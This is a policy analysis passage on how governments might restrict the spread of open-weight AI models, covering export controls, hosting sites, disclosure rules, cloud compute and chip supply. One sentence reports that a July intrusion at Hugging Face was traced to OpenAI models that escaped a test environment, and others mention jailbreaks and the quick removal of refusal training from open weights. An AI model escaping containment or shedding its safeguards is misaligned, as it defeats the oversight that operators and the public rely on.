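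ModelScope grew into a substitute. At the end of July 2023 it had just over 1,000 models and 2 million developers. By April 2026 it had more than 170,000 models and 25 million users, according to ModelScope's own report, *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Hugging Face went from about 365,000 models in October 2023 to 2.96 million in July 2026, so ModelScope grew much faster proportionally but still had only about 6% as many models.

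By 2026, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot were all publishing on Alibaba's site, although L-Squared had thought in 2023 that Chinese companies would be reluctant to publish on a competitor's site.

It is unclear how much of this growth the block caused. Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation started ModelScope in November 2022, six months before the first reported trouble accessing Hugging Face. The site has also given users more than 100 million hours of free computing time, which would attract people even if Hugging Face were not blocked. Interest in AI was also growing everywhere.

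A comparison group would help. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compares software releases by GitHub users in Italy with those in Austria and France in the weeks around Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. Researchers could similarly compare independent developers in mainland China with those in Taiwan or Singapore around September 2023, although mainland developers' use of VPNs would make the result less clear.

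ModelScope has more clearly replaced the supply of files than an international community. Of about 10,250 users it surveyed, 96% said they were willing to publish work they had built on the community's models, but half of all respondents attached conditions or wanted incentives, and only 46% were "very willing".

### Forks around the American chip controls

American chip controls may have pushed Chinese developers towards open models, although they did not cut anyone off from code-hosting sites. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted forks of language-model repositories in the weeks around four American policy events, including the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023. Weekly forks per repository rose by 0.143 in the group they associate with China, or about one extra fork for every seven repositories,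 and by 0.012 in the American group.

The study's weak point is how it identified forks from China. It assigned forks made at or before hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub records events in Universal Time, so the Chinese group would include the whole working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York. It also covers 18 hours of the day, against 6 for the American group. If forks were spread evenly across the day and rose everywhere by the same proportion, the "Chinese" increase would be three times the American one. The measured increase is 12 times as large, so the longer window alone does not explain it, but a rise in Europe or India could.

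The timing also makes it harder to attribute forks to chip controls. DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024, within five weeks of the last of the four events, and a popular new model would attract forks even without the controls.

Jin and colleagues also found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers wrote more papers, relative to Americans, on making AI run with less computing power. They compared numbers of papers, not shares of each country's output, so China's general growth in AI research would explain some of the rise. Their evidence is consistent with the idea that restrictions encourage substitutes, but doesn't establish that they do.

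### Which losses the records can detect

Repository data are least useful for detecting lost access. If a student in Chengdu tries to open Hugging Face and fails, the site's public counts don't record the attempt. Researchers were able to determine when China blocked the site because they tested the network directly.

The data show lost collaboration much better, because they record who worked with whom before and after an event. Wachs could use public profiles and commits to measure Russia's broken ties abroad. But an account's history can disappear when the account is suspended, and the records don't show whether a volunteer stopped contributing out of discouragement or because of a busier job.

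A fall in a country's GitHub contributions after a restriction could mean that the restriction worked, or that it pushed the country to build its own platform, where activity doesn't show up in GitHub data.

### Closing an account and recalling a file

GitHub can suspend an account at once because the account exists only on its servers, but it can't take back code that people have already copied. They can keep working from their copies, though without the project's issues, reviews or later improvements. Restrictions on accounts therefore mostly damage collaboration. After the Linux removals, some people talked of a fork because they could already copy the code, but they would have had to find their own reviewers.

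Model weights depend less on collaboration than open-source code does. In Ye and Zhou's count, only about 1% of the people who committed to organisations' models were outsiders, so a country that lost its Hugging Face accounts would lose few working relationships. One person with a VPN can also download a model and, if its licence allows, upload it to ModelScope for everyone else in China. Colleagues have no similar way to restore a suspended maintainer's position.

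Over a longer period the comparison reverses, because Russian programmers with a copy of Linux can keep developing it, while few teams with a copy of Qwen could train its successor. The code cases are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if new open weights became unavailable. China's block is the closest example, but Chinese companies were soon making leading open models themselves, and most countries have no such companies.

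## Where the spread of open-weight models could be restricted

A government that wants to slow the spread of open-weight models could require developers to get approval before publishing them, pressure the sites that host them, discourage businesses from using them, regulate the cloud companies that run them, or limit the supply of chips. American officials considered or tried some version of each between January 2025 and November 2026, and China drafted its own rules.

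Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, meaning steps that almost everyone has to go through. Downloading is a poor chokepoint because anyone with a copy can pass it on. Governments also need authority over whoever controls the step, and the American government can give orders to an American cloud company but not to Alibaba. Contribution records can show how many developers, sites or companies a rule would have to cover.

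### Published technology and the June 2026 directive

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls. Its rules cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods, but eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Its examples of public availability include open libraries and conferences that anyone can attend.

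Weights that anyone can download and pass on fit this description well, but the licence matters, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) points out. A model under Apache 2.0 clearly qualifies. Meta's Llama licence is a harder case because it requires the largest companies to ask for separate permission.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the export control list for the first time, under the code 4E091. It applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, and exempted published weights. A company with a model above that threshold might have needed a licence to send the weights to one foreign customer, but not to post them on Hugging Face for anyone to download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and formally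 did so in November 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that nobody had ever enforced it.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The government was worried that a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, could help people build cyberweapons. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak had exposed only a handful of minor flaws that the government already knew about.

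The order's legal basis was weak. Commerce used a type of letter that imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public comment. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the provision Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in a few listed countries, while the order covered every foreigner. The essay also argues that answering a prompt may not count as exporting a model, because the user never sees the weights. Commerce could reply that a user might copy the model's abilities through distillation, but the export rules for foreigners inside the United States already exclude compiled programs, even though a skilled person can reconstruct source code from them.

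Rozenshtein thinks export law fits model weights better than it fits access to a model, because the weights are the technology itself. For a closed model, though, a control on weights would affect hardly anyone except foreign employees, since the weights never leave the company's servers. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote use.

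Commerce lifted the order within three weeks, as NCUSCR, a non-profit that promotes US-China dialogue, also reports. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the order had already damaged foreign trust in American AI, and they connect it to two releases. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen a day later. Neither could have trained a model that quickly, so the order could have affected only the timing and advertising of the releases. But it did give foreign customers a good reason to prefer weights they keep on their own machines.

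Anthropic could comply with the letter because it held the only copies of Fable 5's weights. If it had published them, the letter would have had almost no effect.

### Before the developer publishes

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no single organisation can stop the model from spreading. A rule on publishing weights would need to cover only a dozen or so developers, because a few companies release most of the models that others build on. Qwen models alone were the basis for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026.

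In early June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to draw up a framework for testing advanced models before release. The framework is voluntary, and the administration kept the text private. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that the framework left out open-weight models. According to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), officials told executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in August that they were considering adding open-weight models.

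Tech Policy Press attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association. They had been fighting proposals to restrict Chinese open models, and the site argues that they went too far, because a review before release is much milder than a ban. The case for such a review is stronger for open models than for closed ones. A company that finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June, but the publisher of an open model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so it has to find the fault before release.

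A compulsory review could face a First Amendment challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. A review that only records test results would be easier to defend in court than one that lets an official forbid publication.

The bigger problem is that an American review would miss Chinese models, which received more than half of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's count. A reviewer in Washington could refuse to approve a company's adapted version of Kimi K3 while anyone could still download the original.

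China's government is better placed to impose restrictions. It already makes companies pass a security assessment and register before they offer an AI service to the public, and more than 700 large models had gone through this process by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry".

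The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until the list is final, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's "MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI" (October 2026). According to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*, 40 products are joining the registration list, including some from biotechnology and solar power.

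The exemption protects every Qwen and DeepSeek model already online, but new releases may need a licence. Even a simplified licence would let the ministry refuse a release before the weights are out, a power no American official has. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) predicted in July that Beijing would not tolerate the release of ever more dangerous models for long. The October draft is milder than that prediction, probably because free models win Chinese companies users abroad. But it is only a draft, and Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max's weights even though no published rule required it to.

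How much an American restriction would delay the spread of a capability depends on how far behind open models from other countries are. Uren reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found Chinese open-weight models from April 2026 to be four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, depending on the skill measured. Open models have improved since then. Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, as of 3 December. The best closed models were still some months ahead.

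If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, people can download a similar model perhaps half a year later. Software companies can use that time to fix the flaws found with the closed model. A ban on American open releases would lengthen that delay only if American open models would otherwise be the ones to close the gap, and at present they mostly are not.

In 2024 NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, recommended that the government collect evidence on open weights, including how far they lag behind closed models, and act only if the risks crossed set thresholds. That plan suits a situation in which the government can wait, but an open-weight model that crosses a threshold on release day is already public.

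### The site that hosts the weights

Hugging Face is an American company, so the United States could order it to remove particular models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that sanctions and additions to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, would be "on the table" for Chinese AI companies. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had just accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. A year earlier, Kratsios had suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

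If DeepSeek were on the Entity List, American suppliers would need a licence to send it chips or software, but American companies could still download its models. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a panel of officials had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

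Treasury sanctions on a company forbid most dealings with it and might make it illegal for Hugging Face to host its models. But the main sanctions law has an exception for "informational materials", and according to the Harvard Law Review, one litigant has already argued that it covers AI models. An older executive order lets the government block communications technology from foreign adversaries. According to the essay, this order is a poor basis for the June directive because it targets imports, so it would better suit restrictions on Chinese models entering the US. But the order rests on the same sanctions law, so the exception might apply there too.

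Officials have also discussed making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. They would not need to blacklist anyone, because hosting companies that feared lawsuits would probably remove the models themselves.

Removing models from Hugging Face would have a large immediate effect, because a few models account for most of the site's traffic. Many programs download a model again each time they start on a new machine, and these would fail on the first day. Companies without their own copy would have to look for one elsewhere.

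If Hugging Face removed Qwen's models, most users would quickly find a replacement on ModelScope or among Qwen's many derivatives on Hugging Face. Some of these derivatives are repackaged copies that do not name the parent model, so Hugging Face would have to compare the weights to find them. Someone who had slightly retrained a model could dispute the match.

Just Security objects more broadly that export controls on open models would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them. These checks would end open access for honest users and do little to prevent domestic misuse. Few models on Hugging Face currently require users to request permission, so a general requirement would be a drastic change for the site.

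As with the restrictions on GitHub accounts, a fall in recorded activity would not show that use had fallen, because people could have moved to sites and private servers that publish less data about use.

### Companies that build on the models

Businesses that use open-weight models are easier to find than people who download them, and they usually obey the law. Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that in November 2026 the administration was considering a rule that would make American companies publicly disclose which Chinese AI models they use. Three people told Reuters that the rule was meant to discourage use of these models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the government.

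The plan would apply to companies such as Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Qwen. Two Republican committee chairmen had already written to Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, as part of an investigation into the use of Chinese models. Congress was also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

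Officials have more control over government purchasing, since an agency can refuse to buy software that contains a Chinese model without restricting what anyone else uses. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) lists such procurement bans among the measures Washington is using in place of a general ban. The government's own practice has been inconsistent. Reuters found in September that an official American website for searching proposed regulations ran on an Alibaba model.

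The best argument for disclosure is that it costs little and affects the companies that matter most. Firms with many customers care what those customers think, and firms that sell to the Pentagon care even more. A public register would also show which companies rely on which models and for what, which nobody knows now. Download records for Qwen, for example, do not show whether a download came from a bank or a test server.

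It is difficult to decide what counts as using a Chinese model. Composer 2 clearly does, since Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, although the public learned this only after the release. Thinking Machines' Inkling is harder to classify because it borrowed only from DeepSeek's design and Kimi's outputs. A rule that covered Inkling would also cover a good part of American open-model research, but a rule that excluded it would encourage companies to borrow from Chinese models in ways they don't have to report.

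Disclosing a model's origin also reveals little about its risk. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved providers based in the United States, which keeps data and operations separate. John Moolenaar, one of the two chairmen, responds that some risks remain, and he is right that a model can have flaws wherever it runs. But those flaws vary from model to model, and a label of origin does not identify them. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) therefore proposes mandatory safety testing for every model, whatever its country of origin.

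Uren opposes an outright ban because American companies have practical reasons to use these models. The models are cheaper and run on a company's own hardware. Hugging Face needed one to investigate the July intrusion, which Uren traces to OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. A ban also would not affect users in other countries. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Singapore's national model and K2-Think, from the United Arab Emirates, both build on Qwen.

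### The cloud companies that run the largest models

Most people can't run a very large model at home. The main reason is memory, because a computer has to hold all the weights while the model works. The amount is easy to estimate:

memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, and quantized versions use 8 or 4. The table shows the formula's results for a model with two trillion weights and one with seven billion. The third column shows the larger model's memory divided by the 141 gigabytes on an H200, a powerful Nvidia data-centre chip.

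| Bits per weight | Two trillion weights (GB) | H200 chips needed | Seven billion weights (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4,000 | 29 | 14 |
| 8 | 2,000 | 15 | 7 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 8 | 3.5 |

These are minimum figures, because a running model also needs memory for the conversations it is handling. At 8 bits, the larger model needs two servers of eight H200s each, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and are normally found in data centres. The smaller model fits on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, and can run on many phones at 4 bits.

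A patient user could keep the large model on a disk and load only the parts needed for each word. Models of this size often use just a few per cent of their weights at a time. If those weights came to 50 gigabytes and the disk delivered 7 gigabytes a second, each word or part of a word would take about seven seconds, and a 400-word answer would take at least three quarters of an hour. That might be acceptable for a single question, but it would be too slow for an agent that has to write thousands of lines of code.

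A government could therefore control who runs the two-trillion-weight model by regulating data centres, because there are relatively few of them and their owners are easy to find and penalise. It could not control who runs the seven-billion-weight model without searching people's laptops. Regulating data centres would leave most recorded downloads unaffected, because most are of small models, but it would cover the models that are best at programming and hacking, at least for now.

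American rules for cloud companies have so far been about training models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 added a warning sign for companies that rent out computing. Providers were supposed to be suspicious if they were helping certain foreign companies train a model covered by 4E091.

The November 2026 rule is much stricter. It requires a licence for advanced chips sent to any data centre in the world that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres already doing this must get a licence within 90 days. Recommendation systems for online shops and social networks are exempt. The rule took effect on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027.

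Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H200 chip has about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Linked data centres count together, so a provider can't stay under the threshold by splitting a large job between neighbouring buildings.

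At 16-bit precision and 40% of their top speed, 760 H200s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training size at which the January 2025 rule began to apply. The limit would therefore make it very hard to train a leading model on rented chips. But the same 760 chips could run 47 copies of the two-trillion-weight model at 8 bits. They would also be more than enough to adapt one, since Harvey's retraining of Kimi K3 used about 150 chips for two months. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power abroad to adapt large models and serve a good number of customers.

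The rule also depends on where the renter has its headquarters, regardless of which model it runs. A Brazilian bank that rents an American server to run Kimi K3 is unaffected. If the US government wanted to limit the spread of the largest Chinese models, it could require cloud companies to apply for a licence to host them. Judging by the memory figures, most American customers would probably have trouble getting round that requirement.

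Foreign customers could avoid a hosting rule more easily if it covered only American providers. Huawei has a cloud region in Egypt, and Alibaba's business is built around renting servers to people who use its models. Such a rule would probably send some of the American providers' customers to these companies, the result that Graylin and Rosenwasser warn about. The size gap may not last either. Willison was already running a 27-billion-weight model on a laptop in November 2026, and better small models would do some of the work that now needs a data centre.

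### The supply of chips

Every leading model so far has needed a large number of advanced chips. Nvidia sells most of them, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that controls work when they target chokepoints such as chips, the networks that link them and advanced memory. It says these controls raise China's costs, delay its ability to train and run frontier models, and give the United States time to deploy its own.

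There is good evidence that China's developers are short of chips. In July, for instance, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers. The shortage seems to have worsened since. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported in November that the new rule and American companies' action against distillation were disrupting methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. Anthropic, for example, has stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, which could expose a model's reasoning, according to Zhou.

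American chip policy has been inconsistent, which makes its effects harder to judge. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made it easier to sell some chips directly to China by replacing a presumption that licences would be refused with case-by-case review. Ten months later, the government restricted the renting of similar chips abroad. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H200s that Washington had approved, because it wanted them to buy Chinese chips.

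Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the main case against relying on chip controls. Developers now improve models through better algorithms and designs as well as more computing power, and DeepSeek produced competitive models even though the controls limited Chinese companies' computing power. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that the gap between the United States and China narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions.

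The gap might have narrowed faster without controls, so its narrowing does not show that they had no effect. Better algorithms help every company, and one with ten times as many chips can use them on a larger scale. If the computing power needed to reach a given standard fell to a third each year, a company with a tenth of the leader's chips would match the leader's current model after about 2.1 years, when the requirement had fallen tenfold. A lag of five and a half months, the middle of the British institute's range, would correspond to having about 60% of the leader's computing power.

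Chinese companies almost certainly have less than that. If so, something besides chips is keeping them close. Distillation, good engineers and published American research are all possible explanations. Tighter chip controls would still lengthen the lag in this simple model, but each halving of China's computing power would add only about seven and a half months.

None of this would remove models that are already online. A shortage of chips affects who can train the next model and how many customers a company can serve. It reduces the spread of open weights only indirectly, if fewer Chinese companies can train models worth downloading, or if a company short of chips decides to stop publishing its models and sell access to them instead.

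The November rule will most directly affect model adaptation in countries that have little to do with the rivalry between the United States and China. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think too many are passed on to China. Sales to American companies' own data centres there are exempt if the exporter reports them. The Typhoon project in Thailand and AI Singapore adapt other companies' models for local languages. If a Thai company finds it hard to get a licence, it will probably rent chips from an American cloud provider, and Thailand will depend more on American companies even when it builds on Chinese weights.

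Huawei and other Chinese chip makers are working to run PyTorch and leading models on their own hardware, which also limits how far the United States can restrict the spread of these models. If Chinese chips become good enough for training, and factories can make enough of them, the United States will lose its control over chips, the input that is still hardest to copy.

### Taking a capability out of the weights

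None of these controls would stop a criminal from using a small model already on his laptop. A developer can reduce that danger by changing the information the model contains before publishing it.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills". The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot published the new weights on 4 November.

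The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since the previous model. Much of what makes a model good at hacking is probably general skill in reading code and planning, which Moonshot couldn't remove without ruining the model for ordinary programming. Filtering may work better for skills that rely more on specialised facts.

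The method does have an advantage over teaching a model to refuse. Uren cites research from May 2026 showing that people can quickly remove refusal training from open-weight models, and the knowledge is still there when they do. To restore what Moonshot left out, someone would have to collect the material and retrain the model on it. The published scores don't show how long that would take. A useful test would give a small team a fixed amount of computing power and time, and measure how much of the missing 9.5 points it could recover.

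Filtering needs no border checks, and it affects every copy, including those on ModelScope and on private laptops. But each sponsor must be willing to accept a weaker model. A company that filters its data may lose customers to one that doesn't, unless governments in both China and the United States require something similar. Filtering also hurts defenders, since a model that knows less about attacks would have helped Hugging Face's staff less in analysing the July intrusion.
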